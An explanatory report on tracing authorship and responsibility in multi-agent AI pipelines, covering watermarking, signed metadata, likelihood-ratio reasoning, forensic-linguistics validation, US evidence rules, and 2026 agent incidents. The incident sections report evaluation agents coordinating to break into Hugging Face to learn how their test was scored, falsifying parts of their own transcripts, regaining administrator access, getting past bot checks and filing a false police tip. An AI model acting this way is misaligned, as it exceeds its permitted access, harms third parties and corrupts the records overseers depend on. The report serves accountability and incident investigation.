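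Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts. It detected 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. On computer code, it scored 0.55 to 0.57 for telling marked from unmarked text, where 0.5 is chance. OpenAI's system seems stronger on unedited text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the system caught about 80% of 200-token passages at the same target false-alarm rate, and 17% after someone changed a quarter of the words. The two tests used different models and texts, so their results aren't directly comparable.

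Signed metadata is information attached to a file, with a digital signature that anyone can check. The main standard, C2PA, records where content came from, how someone created or edited it, and who signed that information. Because the signature also covers the content, changing 0.05 to 0.5 in a signed file would make the check fail. But OpenAI warns that the metadata can disappear when someone uploads a file, converts it to another format or takes a screenshot.

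| What happens to the leaflet | One watermark key per agent | Provider-wide watermark | C2PA metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the text into an email | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| Someone edits a few words | Usually survives in long passages | Usually survives in long passages | The check fails unless the editor signs the new version |
| Someone rewrites or translates it | Weak or lost | Weak or lost | The check fails unless the translator signs the new version |
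| Another company receives it | An auditor needs the key registry | An investigator needs the provider's detector | Anyone can check the file if the metadata is intact |

When another company's model rewrites the text, the first provider's watermark weakens and the second provider may add its own. Providers use different keys and have no shared detector, so Nemecek and colleagues describe checking such text as an open question. Signed metadata handles this better in principle, since each company can add a signed entry to the file's history. But after an edit, the watermark and the metadata can contradict each other, and the investigator has to find out which one describes the current version.

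### What is in use in late 2026

Provider-wide marks have become common because of the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Act has required providers to make AI-generated text detectable. It exempts "very short text", a phrase quoted by the Australian Computer Society (ACS).

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. According to ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026), the company opened its detector of AI-generated content to the public in October.

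Anthropic uses a watermark based on the same method in every Claude model released since August 2, and users can't turn it off. *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the watermark applies worldwide and that older models will get it too. *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools* (Uko, 2026) describes the signed metadata that Anthropic also adds. But *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) noted on November 20 that most people still had no way to test text for Claude's mark.

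OpenAI's text watermarking system, textGrain, covers eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and API customers worldwide can opt in, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Researchers get access to the detector first, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

Giving each agent its own key is still a research method. For now, a clinic that relies on hosted models can at most learn which provider's model worded the leaflet. Even that may fail for the sentence that matters, the one on dosing, because it is short and factual. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, Anthropic says its mark may not be detectable in short or factual passages.

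## Combining the evidence and stating how sure the finding is

By this point the clinic may have several kinds of evidence about the leaflet, such as a log with gaps, a judge's opinion, some replays and a style test. These differ in strength and may point to different agents, so the investigator needs a common scale to combine them.

### Likelihood ratios and prior odds

The usual scale is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose a classifier chooses among five model families and is right 74.27% of the time, as Ko and colleagues' ATLAS was when both domain and version were new. Assume for now that its errors fall evenly on the four wrong families, so that it names each of them 6.43% of the time. It names family A for a disputed passage, and the only other realistic candidate is family B. The likelihood ratio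 is

74.27 / 6.43 = 11.5

The classifier is therefore 11.5 times more likely to name A if A wrote the passage than if B did. How likely A is to be the author also depends on the prior odds, which are the odds before the test. If the clinic's records put 95% of the pipeline's text with B and 5% with A, then

odds after the test = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (5 / 95) × 11.5 = 0.61

These odds give A a probability of 0.61 / 1.61, or about 38%, so B is still the more likely author even though the classifier named A.

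Out of 1,000 passages, A wrote 50 and B wrote 950. The classifier attributes about 37 of A's passages and 61 of B's to A, so A wrote only about 37 of the 98 passages attributed to it.

The prior is often the weakest part of the calculation. A prior of 5% is right for a passage picked at random, but the clinic is asking about the dosing section. An editing agent on model A was told to make the text clearer and may well have reworded that section. If the investigator considers A and B equally likely before the test, the same result gives A a probability of 92%. A report should give the likelihood ratio and the prior separately, so that a reader who disagrees with the prior can redo the calculation. The investigator also can't count the records used to set the prior again as separate evidence.

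The assumption of evenly spread errors matters just as much. Most of ATLAS's errors wrongly named Claude, which happened for about half of Gemini's texts and a quarter of GPT's. The result "Claude" therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8 over Gemini and 3.8 over GPT. With a prior of 5% for Claude and 95% for Gemini, that result would raise the probability of Claude to only about 9%. The investigator can't work this out from the overall accuracy of 74.27% and needs to know how often the method gives that answer for each candidate's texts.

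### Calibration

Many methods also report a score. A method is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. ATLAS's scores are averages of clipped ratios, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean a 90% probability.

An investigator can turn such a score into a likelihood ratio by running the method on leaflets whose authors are known. Suppose 60 of 200 leaflets by model A score about as high as the disputed one, but only 6 of 200 by model B do. The likelihood ratio is then 0.30 / 0.03 = 10. If none of B's 200 leaflets scored that high, the calculated ratio would be infinite, but the sample is too small to support that. Up to about 1.5% of B's leaflets could score in that range without any appearing in the sample, so the investigator shouldn't claim a ratio above about 0.30 / 0.015 = 20.

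Calibration also depends on how common each author is. MAABench, the collection used to test ATLAS, has equal numbers of texts from each family. In a test like that, the classifier with evenly spread errors is right 74% of the time when it names A, but this falls to 38% in the clinic's pipeline, where A writes one passage in twenty.

### When two methods agree

Suppose a second classifier with the same accuracy also names A. If the two made their errors independently, the investigator could multiply their likelihood ratios to get about 133, which would raise the probability for A from 38% to 88%.

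But if both classifiers rely on word choice, a passage by B that uses words typical of A will probably mislead both. The second result should therefore count only for what it adds to the first. Suppose tests on known texts show that when the first classifier correctly names A, the second also names A 95% of the time, and when the first wrongly names A for a text by B, the second still names A 60% of the time. The second result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.60 = 1.6. The combined ratio is about 18, and the probability for A is 49%. If the second classifier always gave the same answer as the first, it would add nothing.

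Published methods can overlap in this way. Ko and colleagues rebuilt the four strongest methods competing with ATLAS on one underlying language model and trained them on the same texts. On new domains and versions, the four methods' accuracy ranged only from 63.3% to 65.3%. Four matching answers from these methods would be much weaker evidence than four independent answers, because the methods probably share many mistakes. Even methods that work differently can fail for the same reason. ATLAS and one of the four competing methods both became less accurate as the versions they judged got further from the ones in their training data.

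Agreement between two kinds of evidence means more when they have little in common, as with a vendor's log and a style test. A watermark and a style test are partly independent, although heavy rewording weakens both. A replay can support a judge's reading of the log because it tests the judge's suspicion on new runs. Two judges that read the same incomplete log are much less independent, and both will miss whatever the log left out.

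### How errors accumulate

Some findings require several inferences to be right at once. Suppose part of the record is missing and the investigator wants to say that a passage begins at a certain sentence, that model A wrote it, and that a particular agent caused the failure. Earlier figures give a rough idea of the chances:

- LA-CPD put 79.6% of sentences on the right side of the boundaries between human and machine text.
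- ATLAS named the right family for 74.27% of texts from new domains and versions.
- EMFA named the right agent in 66.7% of short logs.

Multiplying them gives

0.796 × 0.743 × 0.667 = 0.39

If the finding also has to name the exact step, EMFA's 50.0% replaces 66.7% and the product falls to 0.30.

These products are only illustrative, because nobody has measured all three methods on the same cases. The first figure comes from stories and news articles, the second from patent abstracts and forum questions, and the third from logs of failed research tasks. The errors may not be independent either. Heavy editing, for example, can both hide a boundary and disguise the model. All three methods could be right as often as 67% of the time if they tended to fail on the same cases, but only 21% of the time if their errors never coincided.

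Removing an inference usually helps more than making it more accurate. If the log records which agent wrote the passage, the investigator doesn't need to find a boundary or identify a model, and only has to determine the cause.

### How forensic linguists validate authorship evidence

Forensic linguists study language to help resolve legal questions, such as who wrote a text. In one case, twelve expressions linked the Unabomber's manifesto to the writings of Ted Kaczynski. Some of them, such as "at any rate" and "presumably", are ordinary, but few people would use all twelve. This reasoning depends on each person having a fairly stable and distinctive way of writing, called an idiolect.

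*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) reviews how language models affect this assumption. A writer can now have a model draft a text, disguise their style or imitate somebody else's. Mikros still considers the basic premise sound, because language still carries evidence about whoever produced it. Mikros recommends treating AI involvement as a competing hypothesis when testing whether a particular person wrote a text. In the clinic's case, this means asking whether an agent could have written a paragraph that resembles the employee's writing.

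Validation starts with error rates, but an average rate isn't enough. In a 2023 study cited by Mikros, Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on English essays by Chinese students, and one detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as machine-written. Even if that detector caught every machine-written text, a positive result for such a writer would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, which is practically no evidence. If the clinic's employee writes English as a second language, the investigator therefore needs error rates for similar writers.

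The test material should also resemble the disputed text in genre, length, language and amount of editing. In another experiment that Mikros describes, attribution was much more accurate in English than in Greek, even though the texts were by the same authors on the same topics. For the leaflet, the best test material is other leaflets from the same pipeline. When reporting results for a named model, the investigator should state which versions they tested, since a claim about "GPT" may not hold for the next release.

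Someone may also have tampered with the text. Replacing letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets lowered seven detectors' average score from 0.64 to −0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Readers don't notice the change, but a simple program can find the foreign characters. The investigator should therefore check for them before running any style test.

Finally, a method should allow an "inconclusive" answer when the evidence is weak or conflicting. The investigator should set the limits for this answer before testing the disputed text, for example by requiring a likelihood ratio of at least 10 in either direction. Anyone who publishes an error rate should say how they counted inconclusive results. Suppose a method is tested on 100 passages of known origin and gets 50 right and 5 wrong, with 45 inconclusive. Its error rate is 5% of all passages but about 9% of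 those it answered, and the second figure matters more to someone the method has named.

Mikros concludes that current AI-text detectors are unsuitable for high-stakes forensic use. Some newer detectors, including ATLAS, do far better in tests. But the human texts in ATLAS's hardest test were patent abstracts and forum questions, so its low error rate there doesn't show how accurate it is on text by second-language writers.

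### What US courts require

American federal courts assess expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering the expert must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the party must show this to be more likely than not, because many courts had been leaving doubts about reliability to juries. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges also consider whether a method is testable, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards governing its use, and how widely the field accepts it.

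If the clinic sued the supplier of its writing agent and an expert relied on ATLAS, Rule 702 would apply. The supplier could object that nobody had tested ATLAS on medicine leaflets or on text that a second agent had edited. The "more likely than not" standard applies to the method's reliability, so the expert's conclusion doesn't need a probability above 50%. A result that raises the probability that model A wrote the text from 5% to 38% can be relevant, although it wouldn't prove authorship by itself.

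In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, describes a gap in Rule 702. If a clinic employee ran a detector and brought the printout to court without an expert, the rule wouldn't clearly apply. The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to impose Rule 702's requirements on such evidence. The version published for comment in August 2025, quoted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple scientific instruments. Most commenters thought this too broad.

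In May 2026, the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence but didn't send it forward. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and would accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. It would also require notice to the other side. An accompanying note lists what a court would usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the kind of case in dispute
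- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- which records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it
- whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why it works.

This checklist is useful even without a rule behind it. ATLAS does fairly well on access because its code is public, but less well on similarity to the leaflet. A judge model its vendor has retired would fail on reproducibility. The note also says that courts should usually reject a process nobody can explain, unless an expert describes how developers trained it and validation studies show a low error rate.

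Rule 707 is not in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether it needs the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI rules project.

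The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for evidence that someone may have fabricated with generative AI, which could include a forged log. To get an inquiry into whether the clinic's log was fake, a party would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated it. The clinic would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic. This draft isn't in force either. Furman reports that only fifteen federal judges in a survey said they had dealt with deepfake issues.

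### A model finding for the leaflet

Suppose the clinic has a complete log and can still run the same model versions. Its written procedure requires staff to check every dose against a reference text, but the editing agent's instructions don't mention figures. The investigator could report the following.

*Authorship.* The editing agent, running on model A, worded the dosing sentence. The writing agent, running on model B, first wrote the 0.5 mg figure. The log contains both outputs, its hashes match those held by an outside party, and both vendors' logs contain the same responses. This evidence is very strong and doesn't depend on a style test. The investigator gives no likelihood ratio because nobody has measured how often such records are wrong. A vendor may have served a different model from the one named in its log.

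The writing agent's conversion was the decisive error. The exact request sent to model B contained the correct dose of 50 micrograms per kilogram, but the answer contained 0.5 mg. In replays, 18 of 20 leaflets were dangerous with the original draft and 6 of 20 with a corrected one, a difference of 60 percentage points (95% interval roughly 30 to 77). This is strong evidence that the conversion contributed to the harm. The six remaining failures suggest that the editing agent sometimes introduces errors itself, but in this run it received the wrong figure and kept it. A proper check by the employee would probably also have prevented the harm. The replays don't show why model B misplaced the decimal point.

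The clinic issued the leaflet and is accountable for it. The employee approved the final version four seconds after opening it, too soon to have done the required check. This is strong evidence that they skipped the check at that point, though they may have checked the dose earlier, outside the system. It is unclear how much of the fault is the employee's. Other staff approved hundreds of leaflets just as quickly, so managers may have known about the practice and tolerated it. The contract may also have required the supplier to test conversions. A likelihood ratio can't settle these questions of duty.

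If only the printed leaflet had survived, the investigator could say that the printed dose was ten times too high and that the clinic had issued it, but not which agent or person had introduced the error. A style test of the whole text might favour model A, with a likelihood ratio measured on similar leaflets, but the evidence on who wrote the dosing sentence would be inconclusive.

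## What investigations of real agent incidents established

In the leaflet case, the investigator at least knows whose agents took part. In real incidents, investigators often have to find that out first. Some can read the operator's records, while others have only the traces that agents leave on other people's websites.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to test GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and a research model it didn't intend to release. The company started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Many began exchanging messages through a shared server, and between July 10 and July 13 several hundred took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

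Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own systems, but nobody connected it with Hugging Face until July 20, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in response to the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

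The credentials were the weakest of these matches because the agents had found some of them on public web pages, where another attacker could have found them too. OpenAI took the overlap to mean only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. An unrelated attacker is much less likely to have used both the same storage account and an OpenAI server. Making the identification secure required records from both companies.

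OpenAI could have noticed earlier, because some of its staff attributed this kind of behaviour to the right evaluation two weeks before the break-in. On June 27, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of how significant the messages were.

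### The outside inquiry

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. They found about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board by July 13, and about 700 of these had taken part in the attack.

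The investigators worked from two collections. The first was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, they had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They estimated that a few thousand more messages remained among the entries they couldn't classify. The second collection contained about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long.

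At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agents that wrote only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and could trace only 25% of them. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. With only the original selection, the inquiry would have missed most of the attackers, and the investigators could not have discovered this from those transcripts alone.

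### Tracing a message to one agent

Most of the agents ran on the same model and had similar tasks, so comparing their wording would probably not have told them apart. The agents named themselves, often after task numbers, but several could share a task and anyone could post under any name. One agent accidentally posted as another. The investigators initially thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, but it was part of the names of two agents with the same task. The second agent had taken over the first one's work.

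Towards the end, some agents began digitally signing their messages. Nineteen of them had published keys and signed 429 messages by July 13, less than 1% of all messages. Nothing independently established which agent held each key, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The transcripts gave a much more reliable link, because they contain the commands that agents used to post. To attribute a message, an investigator:

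1. searches all the transcripts for the command that posted it
2. identifies the agent from the transcript in which the command appears
3. reads the model from the record of that agent's run.

With the larger set of transcripts, the investigators tested the search on another 100 random messages. It found the exact command for 93 of them, a likely author for six, and no author for one. In most of the six cases, the transcript ended too early or a restart had erased part of it.

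Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. If all 99 identified authors were identified correctly, a 95% interval for the true share runs from about 95% to nearly 100%. The conclusion is reasonable, though slightly stronger than this sample alone can support.

The order of events was harder to establish because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for places where the current time appeared in a transcript, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. They tested this by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. An error that large could lead investigators to credit a discovery to the wrong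 agent.

### Who took part, and on which model

The figure of 700 participants is less certain than the authorship of individual messages. The investigators got it by having GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and mark every agent that had attacked Hugging Face or done something clearly meant to help the attack, such as looking for exposed credentials. They give no error rate for this classification. The figure also doesn't distinguish an agent that only looked for a password from the one that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

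About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though the investigators can't rule out a small contribution from other models. Sol agents accounted for about 10% of the 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, so they seem to have been less likely to join the attack.

OpenAI attributes the main chain of events to the research model. Sol agents were a small share of the participants, but OpenAI reports that one ran code on a Hugging Face server and that others read or copied small amounts of private data. OpenAI could separate the models' actions because it had records of which model each agent used. Similarly, UK AISI could trace each of the 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cybersecurity test to a model, 17 to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

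### What caused the attack

A decisive error is much harder to find among hundreds of agents than in the leaflet's four steps. One agent asked the others for Hugging Face credentials and another found some. That second agent later found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, a third ran commands there, and hundreds more joined in. If the investigators had corrected one agent's behaviour and rerun the incident, the attack might well have happened anyway, because other agents were working on the same problems. For example, the agent that set up the main message board didn't know that others had started one about five hours earlier.

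The investigators couldn't test this because OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident, and even its own researchers could no longer access it. The investigators could describe what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but they couldn't run replays as AISI did with Mythos 5.

Orders from other agents don't explain most of the participation either. The investigators had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It classified 97 as hoping to learn how the test would score their answers, but only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to that agent. Even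 so, it wasn't one of the main coordinators of the attack.

The way OpenAI set up the test probably mattered more than any one agent. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack, because agents with harder tasks may work longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to use the board.

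OpenAI also ran an experiment that comes closer to a causal test. It measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that customers normally get. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research setup. If the result holds up, it also strengthens the case that OpenAI's own choices contributed to the incident.

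Wijk and colleagues report that the agents' instructions allowed only one specified way of solving each task and warned that any other would count as a failure. But Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt. Without it, outsiders can't judge whether the wording was clear or how much it encouraged the agents to keep trying.

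### What the inquiry could not settle

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or how well OpenAI had handled detection and response. The inquiry also didn't cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says that on July 19, agents on a different internal model regained administrator access there with material that earlier agents had left behind. Anyone investigating this would have to decide how much of it to attribute to the earlier agents.

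OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning and had them paraphrase the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise, but readers cannot verify this.

The volume of material was also a problem. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked samples by hand but missed some errors for a long time. Sol's analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agent it described, and one summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

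Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. The investigators found no case in which it had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would help, particularly for judgments about motive. It is easier to verify who wrote a message, because a person can look up the command that posted it.

The agents had also falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators couldn't rule out subtler changes.

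### Comparing the two reports

The two reports largely agree on the sequence of events. Wijk and colleagues say that an agent found Hugging Face credentials at around 9:40 on July 10, and that an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers at "around 16:00" on July 11. OpenAI gives the times as 9:41 and 16:07. This agreement supports the reconstructed times, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both reports rely on OpenAI's data.

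OpenAI says that the agent found 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to know how the test would score them. In their sample of 100 agents, learning about the scoring was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The two motives were often hard to separate, and the investigators hadn't carefully checked this part of their analysis.

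The most important difference for attribution is over whether the records are reliable. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the logs and transcripts are separate records. An investigator given a transcript therefore needs to know which system produced it and whether the agent could influence that system. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as critical to security.

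Hugging Face's records offer a more independent check. Forlini reports that the company published its own account on July 29, with code and evidence from its systems, whereas OpenAI's report is almost entirely text. A victim usually can't see an agent's reasoning, but it can use its own logs to see what the agent did after leaving the operator's systems.

### How independent was the inquiry?

Critics object to calling the inquiry independent because OpenAI set the dates, could redact the report and decided whether the investigators could return. They also consider three people and six days far too little for an incident of this size. Some want investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that US air-accident investigators have.

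Wijk and colleagues reply to some of this in their report. They took no payment apart from the computing credits, and OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps they had pointed out. They acknowledge making some drafting and editing decisions partly because they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, but they stand by their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR had already called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

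The critics are right that a company with this much control can limit what an inquiry finds. That control matters most for questions the inquiry left out, such as whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June. It casts less doubt on the findings about who wrote the messages, because the investigators tested how complete their data was and got OpenAI to supply what was missing. But they did this work on OpenAI's premises, so other researchers can't repeat it without OpenAI's cooperation.

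### Working from public traces

Outsiders usually have much less evidence. On May 24, 2026, agents began posting links on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, they made about 13,000 edits in the week after June 16, stopped on June 22 and returned briefly at the start of July. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers then looked for similar traces elsewhere. The agents, which people believed to be OpenAI's, had used the wiki to exchange answers to a timed test.

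Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) cites six independent investigations that linked OpenAI's agents to more than ten other websites. But if they all started from the wiki and searched for the same phrases, a mistake about who operated the wiki's agents would affect all six.

The agents' behaviour alone is weak evidence of who ran them. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. Timing can be more useful. Willison presumes that the edits stopped on June 22 because OpenAI shut the agents down, but they would also have stopped if the agents belonged to another operator that ended their run. The date would be strong evidence if OpenAI's records showed that it ended a matching run then.

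Access keys can identify the wrong person. Fortune (2026) reports that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found agents collecting exposed keys from the web and using them to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The data was meant for the public, so the harm was probably small. But a log that identifies users by their keys would record the agents' requests under the names of people who had left their keys exposed and had nothing to do with the agents.

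*Incident Investigations*, by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, shows how much the available evidence can vary. It consists of five investigations of agent activity on the web, published between September 23 and October 14, 2026. One names the models involved as MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5. Agents on these models tried to register with the EPA, the US environmental agency, and to get past checks meant to block bots. Transluce did not establish that any of them got past the checks.

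These agents were taking part in public benchmark runs. Such runs are normally labeled with the model being tested, which is probably how Transluce could name the models. Knowing the model doesn't identify the operator, because someone other than the developer may have run the benchmark, which is especially likely with openly released models that anyone can run on their own computers.

Transluce lists the model and operator as unknown in two other cases. In one, agents used public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner and answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult test questions. One of the two workflows had spread its code across 42 web addresses. The exact task is known from the question, but this doesn't identify the operator because many developers test their models on the same exam. In the other case, the traces were searches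 of five historical newspaper archives, which Transluce describes only as a possible new agent task. These searches contain even less that could distinguish one operator from another.

| Public trace | What it may identify | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The computer that sent a request | The agent may have gone through someone else's computer |
| Access key | The owner of the key | Anyone could have found an exposed key |
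| Test question | The task the agent was working on | Many developers use the same tests |
| Name or unusual phrase | Agents that shared messages | Other agents may have copied it |
| Start and stop times | A run in an operator's records | Unrelated runs can start or stop at the same time |

None of these traces reliably shows whether a person told the agent to do what it did. The transcripts in the Hugging Face case contain the original task, so investigators could see that the attack wasn't part of it. With only Hugging Face's logs, they would have found it hard to rule out that a person had ordered the attack.

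### Finding the operator of an unknown agent

Suppose the clinic also publishes dosing advice on its website, and an unknown agent changes one of the doses. The clinic could look for the operator as follows:

1. Preserve the website's logs and every version of the page, including changes that someone has already reversed.
2. Search other websites for unusual names or phrases from the edits. The agent may have left more information elsewhere.
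3. Work out what task the agent was doing. If the text matches a benchmark, look for published runs of that benchmark around the same time.
4. Ask the owners of any network addresses and access keys to check their own records, bearing in mind that they may be victims too.
5. Send possible operators the time of the edit and a distinctive piece of its text, and ask them to search their logs.

In the last step, the clinic should withhold at least one detail, such as a second edit that the agent made and reversed. If an operator can describe that edit without being told about it, it has almost certainly found the right run. A match on time alone would be weak evidence if the operator was running thousands of agents at that moment.

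An operator that finds nothing may still be responsible, because it may have searched the wrong logs or deleted the relevant ones. The clinic should therefore ask which systems the operator searched and how far back their records go. If the clinic knows which model was used, it should also ask the model's developer, who may be able to connect the text to a customer's account.

Even a developer with good records may take a long time to recognise its own agent's actions. OpenAI took about a week to recognise its agent's actions in the Hugging Face attack, although the victim had announced the attack publicly. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic found the tip about two months later and included it in its October 2026 review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal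 use*.

The tip had been marked as spam, so there was probably no complaint to alert Anthropic sooner. If the company had deleted its records after 30 days, it might never have been able to connect the tip to its model.

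## What accountability requires of records, reports and liability

Few laws would have required Anthropic to keep the records that linked the false police tip to its model. The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | What it requires | Status | Use in a pipeline of several companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Partial: each company keeps only the logs it controls |
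| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems | Formally in force, with little effect yet | Protects the system from changes after an incident, but creates no shared record |
| EU code of practice | Incident reports from developers of the most capable models | Voluntary, in use | Covers the model, but not the other agents or the people |
| California's SB 53 | Short reports of "critical safety incidents" | In force | Almost none |
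| New York's RAISE Act | Reports of the same kinds of incident | Due to start in January 2027 | Almost none |

### Who has to keep logs

The AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but they apply only to high-risk systems, meaning those with certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, or those that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. Under the current wording of Article 12, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system must be able to log events that help people identify risks and monitor how it works. The article lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Other high-risk systems could arguably comply without recording the exact text a model received or which draft a person approved.

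Articles 19 and 26 require a system's provider and the organisation using it (the deployer) to keep logs "under their control". If the leaflet pipeline were high-risk, the clinic and the provider of each high-risk system would keep their own logs, but neither article requires these logs to match. Article 25 could help because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. That contract could sensibly include a shared run identifier. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added fines for breaking the Article 25 rule.

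The same amendment postponed all these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with listed uses and from August 2, 2028 to those in regulated products. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The leaflet pipeline would probably be exempt anyway, since writing leaflets isn't a listed use. If it calculated doses for individual patients, it might count as a medical device. The clinic could then become the provider, because under Article 25, anyone who gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose is considered its provider.

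### Which incidents companies have to report

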